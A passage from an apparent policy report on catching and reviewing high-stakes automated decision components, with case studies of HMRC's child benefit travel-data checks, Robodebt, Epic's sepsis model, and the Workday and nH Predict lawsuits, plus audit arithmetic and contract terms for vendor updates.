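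| Components audited, out of 400 | Chance of finding at least one mistake if 20 are misclassified | The same chance if 4 are misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65% | 19% |
| 60 | 96% | 48% |
| 120 | More than 99% | 76% |

A sample of 60 would catch, on average, only 3 of the 20 mistakes, so the audit is mainly useful as a warning of wider problems. If the auditors find a misclassified component, the agency should look for others from the same team or with the same excuse, and then consider reclassifying the whole group. If they find none, the error rate is probably below 5 percent, but a handful of harmful components could remain. If only 4 were misclassified, the audit would miss all of them about half the time.

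The calculation also assumes auditors recognize every mistake they see. If they recognize only 70 percent, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 88 percent, which is still useful. At a day or two per component, the audit would take 60 to 120 working days. An agency could spread that over a year, as long as project teams don't know in advance which components the auditors will draw.

A sample can't include a component that is missing from the list, so before drawing the sample, the auditors should compare the list with other records, such as contracts, data-sharing agreements and the templates for letters to the public. Porat said of California that even when an agency had a contract for a system, his department didn't know how or whether the agency used it. Auditors can't learn that from the contract alone, but they can use it to identify whom to ask.

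### The burden on small agencies

An official in a small agency could reasonably object that all this creates work for people who have nothing to report, and that it rewards filling in forms over making systems safer. Some evidence supports both complaints.

California's 2025 survey went to bodies such as the Court Reporters Board and the California African American Museum, and 175 agencies returned it. Only ten reported a high-risk system at any stage, and six of those changed their answers. The Government Digital Service began offering British public bodies tailored support sessions in July 2025, which suggests that many could not easily produce the records alone.

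Estimates of the cost of full risk assessments are much less convincing. According to CalMatters, legislative staff estimated that a California bill requiring these assessments would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, even though agencies had just reported no high-risk systems. At $200 million a year, assessing the six systems now on the list would cost more than $33 million per system. The staff must have expected either far more systems or extraordinarily expensive assessments.

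The evidence of box-ticking is stronger. Australia requires agencies to publish statements about their use of AI. In *AI Transparency in Practice*, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair recommend revising the standard so that agencies can't comply "formally" without giving meaningful information. Open Forum's *Agencies must embrace AI transparency* adds that there are no penalties for ignoring the requirement and no central register of who has complied. Das and colleagues warn that Canada's register could turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise", although they studied the register's entries rather than how officials behave.

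Copeland and Glaberson go further, arguing that registers make matters worse because creating one means accepting that agencies will use these systems and then building a bureaucracy around them. They are right that a register can't stop a harmful system. But COMPAS and the unemployment fraud scores were in use while the official count was zero, so leaving systems off a list doesn't keep agencies from using them.

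Small agencies could get a lighter version of the procedure. An agency with no components that touch a person's money or rights could file one signed page a year, and several small agencies could share one outside classifier. Their components would go into the same random audit pool as everyone else's, so an agency with 4 of the 400 components could expect an auditor to examine one of them about every other year.

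## Testing and approving the component on its own

Once a component meets the trigger, someone has to decide whether it can go ahead. The review starts with the law because legal advice is cheap, and an agency that learns its method is unlawful can skip weeks of testing.

### A written legal opinion

The agency should ask the lawyer a narrow question. The invented agency could ask about its debt letters, "May we demand repayment because two income records differ, if the person hasn't replied?" It should attach the draft letter and a worked calculation for someone with irregular earnings. If it asks only whether the program is lawful, it may get a sound answer to a different question, as Robodebt's officials did.

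The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) reports that outside advice has since confirmed that the country's tax office and benefits agency comply with the rules on confidentiality, tax file numbers and privacy when they exchange records. Those rules govern how the records are shared, but whether a debt is lawful also depends on what the benefits agency concludes from them.

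The Royal Commission made six recommendations about what a budget proposal should contain.

| Number | Recommendation | Government's position in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 15.1 | State whether the proposal needs new law to operate lawfully, separately from any law needed to authorize the spending | Accepted and implemented |
| 15.2 | Include any legal advice on whether it needs new law | Accepted in principle, with summaries in place of the full advice |
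| 15.3 | State whether the Australian Government Solicitor has reviewed that advice and agrees with it | Accepted and implemented |
| 15.4 | Word the checklist so that readers can see who advised on which legal risks | Accepted and implemented |
| 15.5 | Document the assumptions and data behind measures to enforce welfare rules | Accepted, still in progress |
| 15.6 | Give that documentation to the Department of Finance to test | Accepted and implemented |

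By February 2026, officials were also reporting recommendation 15.5 as implemented. The government had adopted a weaker version of 15.2, arguing that ministers would find short summaries more useful than full legal opinions. Summarizing had already made a lawyer's objection to Robodebt less clear, although the government's argument is plausible given how many proposals ministers have to read.

NACC wanted a stricter rule, under which an independent adviser would give a formal written opinion that the measure complies with the law, and officials would attach it to the proposal. An agency can satisfy both concerns by having the lawyer write and sign the summary, supported by the full opinion.

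None of the six recommendations requires officials to get legal advice. NACC described them as including such a requirement, but they cover only advice that already exists. The government also lets officials state that they could not determine whether a proposal needs new law. Legal advice should be compulsory for any component that meets the trigger, and if officials cannot determine whether the component needs new law, it should be put on hold.

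The NACC's view is that independent advice would very likely have kept Robodebt from going ahead without new legislation. This is a judgment about something that never happened, but it has good support. Social Services' lawyers had objected, and in September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. The adviser has to be independent, because pressure can affect the advice. The Royal Commission found that other legal advice, from 2017, was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

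### Measuring how often it is wrong

Suppose the agency runs its debt software on 100,000 people and has overpaid 5 percent of them. The software correctly flags 90 percent of those 5,000 people, or 4,500. It also wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 95,000, or 9,500. Of the 14,000 people who get a letter, 68 percent owe nothing. The supplier could still truthfully advertise the software as 90 percent accurate, because it is right about 90,000 of the 100,000 people.

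The result depends heavily on how common overpayments are among the people tested. The table keeps the same software and changes only that.

| People really overpaid | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,900 | 92% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 9,500 | 68% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 8,000 | 31% |

A trial on the most suspicious files will therefore look much better than a launch across the whole caseload. A second check can greatly reduce the number of wrong flags. If checking payroll records clears 80 percent of the wrong flags in the 5 percent case and none of the correct ones, the wrong flags fall from 9,500 to 1,900, or 30 percent of all remaining flags.

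To find the real error rate, the agency needs experienced officers to investigate a random sample of the letters it is about to send. They should collect payslips as they would have done before, without seeing what the software concluded. Suppose they check 300 cases and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent. The test can therefore rule out error rates well above 1 percent, but not 1 percent itself, which would mean 2,000 false debts in 200,000 letters. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate, so the agency would need about 3,000 clean cases to lower that limit to 0.1 percent.

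People who don't reply can badly distort a trial's result. Suppose the agency writes to 1,000 people and 600 reply, of whom 300 prove they owe nothing. The agency treats the 400 who don't reply as overpaid and reports that 30 percent of its letters were wrong. If half of those 400 also owed nothing, the true figure is 50 percent.

Some of the 400 may have moved, been in hospital or thrown the letter away as a scam. The agency should draw perhaps 100 of them and try to reach them by phone, through a relative or adviser they have authorized, or at their door. It should also check their employers' records. Until then, it should report the 400 as "unknown".

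### The UK child benefit case

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents generally have to live in the UK to get it, but apart from a check when a child turns 16, HMRC relies on them to report changes, so it kept paying some people who had moved abroad. In 2021 HMRC began discussing a solution with the Home Office, the interior ministry, which holds records of international travel.

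The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives the fullest account. The Home Office warned HMRC that the travel data could only be the start of an enquiry. Airlines supply the records before departure, so someone who cancels a trip at the last minute can appear to have left. The pilot data also covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry could appear to still be abroad.

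The pilot ran from March to December 2024. HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax from wages, for signs of a continuing UK job. That check removed 527 people, and other checks removed 79. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

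HMRC found 61 percent of the families ineligible and regarded the pilot as a success, since it found fraud or error in about 50 percent of its other child benefit enquiries. It estimated a return of 14 to 1, when the government normally expects at least 3 to 1. But HMRC had also stopped the payments of 1,411 eligible families. Some of the 61 percent may have been eligible too, because HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply.

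Three things changed before the wider launch in August 2025:

- Staff moved the PAYE check to the end of the process. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not yet available, and it thought the check too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them.
- People who had traveled to most European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC had not tested it.
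- The travel records went back five years, up from 12 months. Nobody had planned this, and HMRC noticed it only after the launch.

Staff made the first two decisions at a workshop in May 2025. A minister later told the UK Parliament (2025) that HMRC had left out the PAYE check "to streamline the process".

A cross-government board had reviewed the data sharing and recommended the expansion, but its remit did not cover what HMRC did with the data afterwards. HMRC did not tell the board about the planned changes before it got final approval in July. The board has since introduced an annual check for such changes, but this would probably have come too late here, because HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants in about three months.

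| | Pilot | First rollout | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | March 2024 | August 2025 | March 2026 |
| PAYE check before contact | Yes | No | Yes |
| Payment during the enquiry | Stopped at once | Stopped at once | Continues for at least a month |
| Enquiries | 3,656 | 23,794 | About 4,100 by July 27, 2026 |
| Closed enquiries that found the person eligible | 39% | 61% | Just over half of about 650 |

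By late July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 people as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, according to the latest figures, which its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee. Neither number is exact. Once the problems emerged, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it may have counted some people who had left the country as eligible. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reported that HMRC also assumed about 5,600 people who had not responded had left the country. Some of them may still have been eligible.

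Restoring the PAYE check would have helped fewer families than the attention it received might suggest. The simpler version that HMRC brought back in the fall of 2025 cleared 5,327 people, which leaves about 9,000 eligible families whose payments HMRC would still have stopped. The larger mistake was stopping the money before asking, which HMRC had also done in the pilot. At 2026 rates, a family with two children would miss about £360 over eight weeks, even if HMRC paid it back later.

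HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff took a manual step to suspend each payment. A trigger limited to fully automated decisions would not have covered the scheme. The trigger based on effects would have applied on four grounds, because the scheme stopped payments, counted a failure to reply against people, used travel records for a new purpose and depended on savings from ending claims.

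### What the pilot showed about Northern Ireland

People in Northern Ireland often fly out from a local airport and return through Dublin, then cross an open land border, so the travel records show them leaving but not coming back. HMRC investigated 826 claimants there in the first rollout, and 744 of them (90 percent) were eligible.

HMRC could have seen this in the pilot if someone had broken the results down by region. The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate* reports that the pilot flagged 129 families in Northern Ireland, of whom only 28, or 22 percent, had left. Allowing for chance, the true rate was probably between 15 and 29 percent, far below the 61 percent for the pilot as a whole. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs that the pilot had probably covered only about 140 cases there, which may have been too few to reveal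 the problem, but a sample of that size was large enough to show so wide a gap.

Asking local advisers would have been even quicker. Advice NI, a charity that HMRC helps to fund, told The Detail that it could have warned HMRC but nobody had consulted it (*HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*). The Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended consulting advocacy groups for the same reason.

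### Deciding whether to expand

HMRC's internal auditors reported in December 2025 that the scheme had no senior responsible owner and no forum responsible for approving the move from pilot to normal operation. Staff had made important decisions at too low a level, without a formal risk assessment. The team had not involved HMRC's customer service specialists in writing the letters. The National Audit Office largely agreed, but it did not want the experience to discourage HMRC from continuing to try new ways to find fraud.

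Before a pilot starts, the agency should write down what result would count as a failure, including the largest acceptable share of people wrongly affected and a separate limit for each group where that share is likely to differ. When the pilot ends, someone outside the team should compare the piloted version with the one about to launch. If their data, checks, letters or staff differ, as all four did in HMRC's case, the pilot's results no longer fully apply and the agency needs to test the changes.

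The expansion should happen in steps. HMRC began slowly, opening about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, but the weekly number then jumped from 268 to 1,438 in mid-September. The first people contacted had already had a month to reply by then, so HMRC could have examined their cases before increasing the numbers. When it restarted in March 2026, it opened only 50 enquiries a week, had a separate team check every case, and phoned claimants to ask whether they understood the letters.

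### Separate money and a person who can say stop

The invented agency should give the three components that need review their own budget line so that the rest of the program can go ahead on schedule. It should also leave the expected recoveries out of its spending plans until the debt letters pass their tests. Otherwise, people will look for reasons to disregard a failed test.

The UK government announced the expansion in the Autumn Budget 2024, using interim results from a pilot that was still running, and expected to save about £350 million over five years. HMRC planned to save £128 million in the first year but saved about £60 million. Marks now expects the five-year total to fall short as well. To reduce the shortfall, HMRC is considering looking further back in the travel records, with new safeguards. Searching a longer period was one of the changes that caused problems in 2025, so this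 proposal needs its own test.

Finance ministries can reasonably object that they have to forecast something. They could publish the estimate but keep it out of the spending plans, or count only what a completed pilot has confirmed. They should also subtract the cost of handling disputes and repaying people. HMRC took more than 22,500 calls from claimants in the first rollout, and had not yet worked out the cost of fixing the problems by the time of the audit.

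Someone also needs the power to stop the component. The program's senior responsible owner is a poor choice because that person is accountable for the timetable and the savings. A senior official responsible for correct payments would be better, provided they are named on the approval and the software has a switch that stops the letters without shutting down the portal.

HMRC had planned weekly meetings that could halt the scheme, according to The Detail, but had no single owner to act on the findings. It realized around mid-October that it needed to act, but kept opening new enquiries until the end of the month. It opened 5,240 in the week beginning October 20, more than in any other week.

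A written limit would make the decision easier, for example "pause if more than 40 percent of the first 500 people contacted turn out to be eligible". The agency should apply the limit the same length of time after each letter, because people who can prove their eligibility tend to reply first. It also needs reliable counts. HMRC told MPs in January 2026 that it had resumed payments to 17,048 people. In March, after finding recording errors, it put the number of eligible people at 13,700, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

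### The cost of waiting

Separate review takes time, and delaying a good system can harm claimants as well as taxpayers. Suppose a mother of two moves abroad and mistakenly believes she can keep her child benefit. If nobody checks for five years, she could owe nearly £11,700 at 2026 rates. If a matching system flagged the move after three months, she would owe about £600.

The evidence on how long reviews take is limited, but in the UK case they were not the main cause of delay. Four years passed between the first talks with the Home Office and the launch. The board's two reviews together took about five months of that. The first ran from the business case to approval of the pilot, and the second from the pilot results to approval of the expansion. Much of the remaining time was spent finding a legal basis for sharing the data and running the pilot. A review that also covered HMRC's letters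 and suspensions would have taken longer. The internal audit that found the main weaknesses was finished about two months after the problems became clear.

A rough calculation suggests that two more months of review would have been worth it. HMRC expected to save £128 million in the first year, which covered the eight months from the launch to the end of the financial year. That is £16 million a month, so a two-month delay would have postponed about £32 million in savings. The actual shortfall was £68 million, partly because HMRC had to stop opening cases for four months. This comparison assumes that the review would have found the problems. Some of the lost savings may also still arrive later.

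The testing need not be expensive. If an officer needs three hours to investigate each of 300 cases, the work takes 900 hours, or about six weeks for four people. That is a small expense for a 100 million program, but it takes experienced officers away from other cases. HMRC's difficulty in finding such staff suggests that getting them could be the hardest part to arrange.

Some components can't be split off. For example, an agency can't launch a new payment system without the part that calculates what each person is owed. It can still run the old and new systems side by side for a few payment cycles and investigate every case in which the new one calculates a lower payment. After the launch, it can have an employee review any reduction until it knows the error rate. If the old machines are about to fail, the agency may have to launch before it finishes testing. It should then keep paying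 people the old amount whenever the two calculations differ, and accept that it will overpay some of them.

If two parts only have to be built together, the agency can still leave one of them switched off until it passes its tests.

A lighter review is enough when a mistake is easy to undo and affects few people. If address matching leads only to a phone call, and payments continue until an employee has spoken to the claimant, the agency could use a one-page legal opinion, a sample of 60 cases and a weekly cap on new cases. A lighter review could also be enough when the agency applies an already tested method to similar people, with the same data, checks, letters and staff. Neither a small budget nor a promise that an employee will approve each case justifies a lighter review. If someone could lose their income by not replying, the component needs the full review.

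## Software suites and vendor updates in companies

A company can end up with a high-stakes component without ever deciding to launch it, because the component comes inside software it bought for another reason or in an update to software it already has. A government agency that builds its own debt software, by contrast, has to decide at some point to launch it.

Suppose a retailer replaces its old payroll computers with a personnel suite, a set of linked programs that one supplier sells together. The business case is about payroll errors and server costs. The suite also handles recruitment and can rank applicants, but the retailer's recruiters leave the ranking off. Two years later, an update makes the ranked list the first thing they see when they open a vacancy. Recruiters will now rarely reach the applicant ranked 400th, although the retailer has bought nothing new.

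### What sets off a company's own checks

Most large companies have checks that could catch the ranking, but each check starts with a particular event.

| Control | What sets it off | What it examines | Why it could miss the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | A new contract, a renewal or spending above a limit | Price, terms, the supplier's finances | The existing subscription covers it |
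| Change ticket | A planned change to a live system | Outages, and how to undo the change | The supplier makes the change on its own servers |
| Security review | A new supplier, or data going somewhere new | Access and leaks | Same supplier, same data |
| Bank model inventory | Software that meets the bank's definition of a model | Accuracy, limits and use | Staff don't recognize it as a model |

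In the EU, companies must also assess high-risk uses of personal data before those uses begin. This duty applies even when a company buys nothing new, but someone has to notice that the use has changed.

Suppliers of office software have recently made such changes on a large scale. In January 2025, Google added its Gemini assistant to its Workspace business subscriptions and raised their price, so companies that had declined to buy Gemini as an add-on got it anyway. That fall, Microsoft began automatically installing its Copilot app on Windows computers that had its office programs, unless an administrator opted out. In January 2026, it switched on Anthropic's models within Copilot by default for most business customers, which changed whose models could process their documents. It left those models off by default in the EU and the UK, which shows that a supplier can ship the same feature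 switched off.

A manager can ask one of these assistants to summarize 50 résumés and name the best five. The assistant then does the same job as the ranking tool, though it wasn't designed to judge people. A company that reviews only the features its suppliers advertise would miss this use.

### What replaced the 2011 guidance for banks

Banks have the most developed version of these controls. From 2011, US regulators expected them to keep track of their models, test them independently and monitor them, under guidance known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the other two federal banking agencies jointly replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

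The new guidance keeps several useful ideas. It describes an inventory of models in use or under development as common industry practice. Validation, meaning a test of whether a model works as expected, generally comes before first use. Extending a model to a new purpose calls for further analysis. "Effective challenge" requires experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get changes made. Many government reviewers did not have both. Banks should also validate products they buy, even if the supplier withholds the code and data.

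The guidance is weaker on scope and enforcement. It excludes generative AI and agents. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so a system like Michigan's MiDAS would probably not count as a model. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, says the guidance is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets and that regulators won't criticize a bank for not following it.

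The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and a model's importance depends on its purpose and on measures such as the size of the portfolio it affects. If a fraud filter wrongly locks 300 customers out of their accounts, the bank may lose almost nothing and could rate the filter as immaterial. Consumer protection law still applies to the filter, but people relying on the bank's model inventory might not review it.

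The American Bankers Association welcomed the change. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, agreed that the old framework fit generative AI badly but objected that the agencies had removed it without replacing it.

The OCC partly filled that gap in November with OCC (2026), a framework for bank examiners that calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. It suggests that banks classify a system by its possible consequences, its freedom to act and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. The framework sets no requirements, but as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026)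 explains, a bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change.

| Component in a bank | April 2026 guidance | November 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Learned credit score | Covered | Mostly left to the April guidance |
| Agent that can freeze a payment | Excluded if it uses AI | Covered |
| Generative tool that summarizes loan files | Excluded | Covered |
| Fixed rule that closes accounts after three alerts | Probably excluded | Unclear, as it is mainly for generative AI and agents |

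The fixed rule in the last row could do the most harm to a customer, and neither document clearly covers it. A bank can cover such rules itself by listing every system that can refuse, freeze or close something, whether or not the system counts as a model.

Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group for state bank regulators has also published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, including many that are too small for the federal guidance.

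Small banks also have trouble getting information from suppliers. Many rely on an outside company's "core" system to keep their accounts and process payments. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that federal regulators proposed closer supervision of these companies in September 2026, saying that the companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. A bank will struggle to list a scoring function in its inventory if the supplier hasn't disclosed it.

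### Epic's sepsis warnings

In 2018, Epic Systems added a model to its patient-record software for hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A high score can trigger an alert to a doctor or nurse, who decides what to do, so the model is a decision-support tool. It is also a high-stakes component, because a missed warning can delay treatment and false alarms take staff away from other patients.

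Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis model by 2021, when University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared the model's scores from 38,455 hospital stays with whether each patient met clinical criteria for sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model got 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

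At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases. In 183 of the 843 stays, the patient had not received timely antibiotics, so staff had already acted in most of the others.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which are an imprecise guide to when a patient became ill. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so this input could make the model look accurate without making it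 useful.

Epic released a second version in 2022 without these problems, and hospitals could adjust it to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They also ran the original in the background on the same patients, which gives a much better comparison than setting the new results beside the 2021 study.

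| | Original, 2021 study | Original, 2026 study | Version 2, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient stays or visits | 38,455 | 227,091 | 227,091 |
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 33% | 60%, set by the researchers | 60%, set by the researchers |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 was better at every site, but it was still wrong about at least 74 percent of the patients it flagged. That error rate may be acceptable for a warning that leads only to a quick check at the bedside. The results also leave out 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases at each site, in which patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available.

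The score needed to catch 60 percent of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that copied its alert level from elsewhere could therefore miss many cases or give its staff too many warnings, even with the better model. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

The sepsis model fits the bundling pattern fairly well. Hospitals bought the records system to run the whole organization, and the model came with it. But they still had to decide whether to use the alerts, so a committee of doctors and data staff could have tested the model on past patients first. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without such a test. Hospitals that relied on Epic's figures still didn't know whether the model would warn staff before they noticed the sepsis themselves, which was the main question.

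From January 2025, a US federal rule required suppliers of certified records systems to give hospitals and other users information about the predictive tools they supply, including the training data and how the supplier tested validity and fairness. That December, the government proposed removing the requirement. The Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance treated software that raises sepsis alarms as a medical device, and a January 2026 revision loosened the agency's approach to some decision-support software. A hospital that wants the test results should require them in its contract, which will still apply if the rules change.

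### Applicant screening in Workday

Workday sells software for personnel and finance, and its recruitment functions can assess how well applicants match a job. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Workday denies discriminating and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

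In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed part of their hiring to its software. In May 2025, she allowed the age claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which lets other rejected applicants over 40 join. Workday had said in a filing that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period. That figure includes every rejection, whether a person or software made it, so it indicates how large the group could be but not how many people an algorithm rejected.

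In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss further claims, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026) lists claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law. Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights laws didn't apply. At a hearing, the judge called this argument "odd" because it would subject the company to "the laws of all 50 states", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated.

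Employers often buy suites like Workday's to replace older personnel systems, so bundling is plausible here. But the lawsuit involves many employers, and it hasn't established how any of them approved the screening. Part of the screening came from HiredScore, a maker of AI recruitment tools that Workday bought in 2024. In July 2025, the judge extended the age case to HiredScore's features and ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled them. Enabling them was a choice that those employers' lawyers or personnel managers could have reviewed.

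An employer would have struggled to find the alleged pattern on its own, though. If 100 companies each reject the same man once, each sees one ordinary rejection, and only the supplier can see all 100. A large employer can compare how often the ranking puts older and younger applicants near the top, but a small one may have too few vacancies to learn anything from this, so it depends on tests the supplier has run across many customers.

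### nH Predict and the length of care

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that the US government pays for, mostly for people aged 65 and over. When a patient leaves the hospital for a nursing home or rehabilitation, the insurer decides how long it will pay. The nH Predict tool compares a patient with past patients to estimate how long they will need care. In 2020, UnitedHealth Group bought the tool's maker, naviHealth, which managed this kind of care for insurers.

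The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealthcare in November 2023. That month, Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* reported that the proposed class action could involve thousands of people in 21 states. The case was still going on in September 2026, when social media posts presented it as breaking news about an AI with a 90 percent error rate. In response, Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, explained how old the case was in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

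| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment to deny care | Alleged; the company says the tool is a guide and does not decide coverage |
| More than 90 percent of denials were reversed on appeal | Alleged |
| Claims for breach of contract and of good faith can go ahead | Ruled by the judge in February 2025, without deciding whether they are true |
| UnitedHealth must hand over documents about the tool | Ordered in March 2026 |
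| UnitedHealth's denials of care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent of requests in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022 | Found by the staff of a Senate subcommittee in 2024, from company records |

*Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026), a commentary hostile to the company, reports the allegation about appeals and the order to produce documents. Even if the 90 percent figure is right, it isn't the tool's error rate, because the patients who appeal, like Michigan's claimants, aren't a random sample. If the insurer denies 1,000 requests, 10 patients appeal and 9 win, we learn little about the other 990 patients, some of whom may have been too ill to appeal.

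The Senate figures are more reliable, but they also don't isolate the effect of nH Predict. The subcommittee's staff found that denials rose while the insurer was introducing several measures to automate its approval process. Of the three company cases, this is the closest to a wider transformation plan, although UnitedHealth did not acquire the tool by accident, since predicting and managing this care was naviHealth's business. The insurer's medical directors and compliance staff could have compared the predictions with how long patients actually needed care.

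UnitedHealth had told patients in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the coverage decisions, which is why the contract claims survived. Since 2024, Medicare rules have required insurers to base these decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, so a predicted length of stay can't be the only reason to stop paying. The default still favors the insurer, because payment ends unless the patient appeals.

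### Contract terms and change rules that reopen review

A company can apply the same kind of trigger as a public agency when it first buys a suite. To catch later changes, it needs the supplier's help, which it can write into the contract:

*The supplier will give 60 days' notice before it adds or changes a function that scores, ranks, recommends or acts on a person. This includes replacing the underlying model.*

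*The function will stay off until a named manager at the customer turns it on.*

*With the notice, the supplier will provide its test results, including results for different groups of people, and let the customer run the function on its own records without affecting anyone.*

*The customer will reassess the function whenever its model, data, cutoff, purpose or permitted actions change, or it is used on a different group of people.*

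The first sentence has to describe what the function does, because suppliers can use other names for it. The retailer's ranked list might appear in the release notes as "improved candidate search". Urgent security fixes need an exception, but only if they don't change anyone's score.

Running a function silently is practical. The four health systems did it when they kept the old sepsis model running in the background. The retailer could do the same with its ranking for a month, while its recruiters choose whom to interview without seeing it. If 20 of the 100 people they picked ranked below 400th, the ranking would have hidden good candidates.

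The last sentence includes permitted actions because AI agents can act without a person approving each step. A tool that drafts rejection emails for a recruiter may need only a quick review. If an update lets the tool send those emails, applicants can be rejected without anyone reading their applications.

These terms can also delay improvements. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original sepsis model, according to Wong and colleagues, although version 2 did better at every site they tested. A hospital that left version 2 off until a committee's next meeting would keep getting the worse warnings. The 60 days should therefore also be the customer's deadline for reviewing the update, and the review should compare the new version with the one already running.

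Large customers can probably negotiate most of this, but small ones often have to accept the supplier's standard contract. OCC (2025) describes a request for comments in which the regulator asked community banks about their difficulties with contract terms, oversight and due diligence. Small companies could negotiate through a trade association or user group, which could also share one set of test results.

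A company that gets none of these terms can still change its own rules. It can open a change ticket for each supplier update and add a question to every ticket asking whether the change affects how the software scores, ranks or acts on people. Somebody outside the department that uses the software then has to read the release notes. If a suite has four updates a year with 200 items each, reading them at two minutes per item takes about 27 hours a year.

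If a manager pastes 50 résumés into an office assistant, the company won't find out from release notes. It therefore needs a rule that nobody may use a general-purpose tool to rank or reject people until someone has reviewed that use. It should also give managers an approved way to get through the résumés, or they will probably ignore the rule.

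## Catching a component that is already in use

Some high-stakes components will already be running when an organization starts reviewing them, and others will get past the review. Once a component is in use, a reviewer can examine the decisions, appeals, complaints and unanswered letters it has produced, as well as the plans and contracts. Robodebt produced all of these for three years before it ended, so the reviewer also needs to know how people dismiss such warning signs.

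### Five signals and how each one misleads

| Signal | What it may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A jump in adverse decisions | The software is deciding against people whom staff used to clear | The agency planned the jump and reports it as success, or people stop applying and refusals never rise |
| Many successful appeals | Decisions collapse once somebody looks at them | Few people appeal, and those who do may have unusually clear evidence |
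| Few replies to notices | People didn't receive or understand the notice | The agency counts silence as agreement |
| Complaints that describe the same error | The fault is in the method | Staff log each complaint as a separate service problem |
| Staff warnings | The people closest to the cases can see mistakes | Managers put the warnings down to dislike of change, which is sometimes true |

Suppose the invented benefits agency sends 20,000 demands for repayment and 10,000 of them are wrong. Only 500 of the wrongly billed people, or 5 percent, appeal, and 400 of them win. The agency can truthfully report that it reversed 2 percent of its demands, although half of them were wrong. The 80 percent success rate on appeal is a better warning, but it overstates the error rate.

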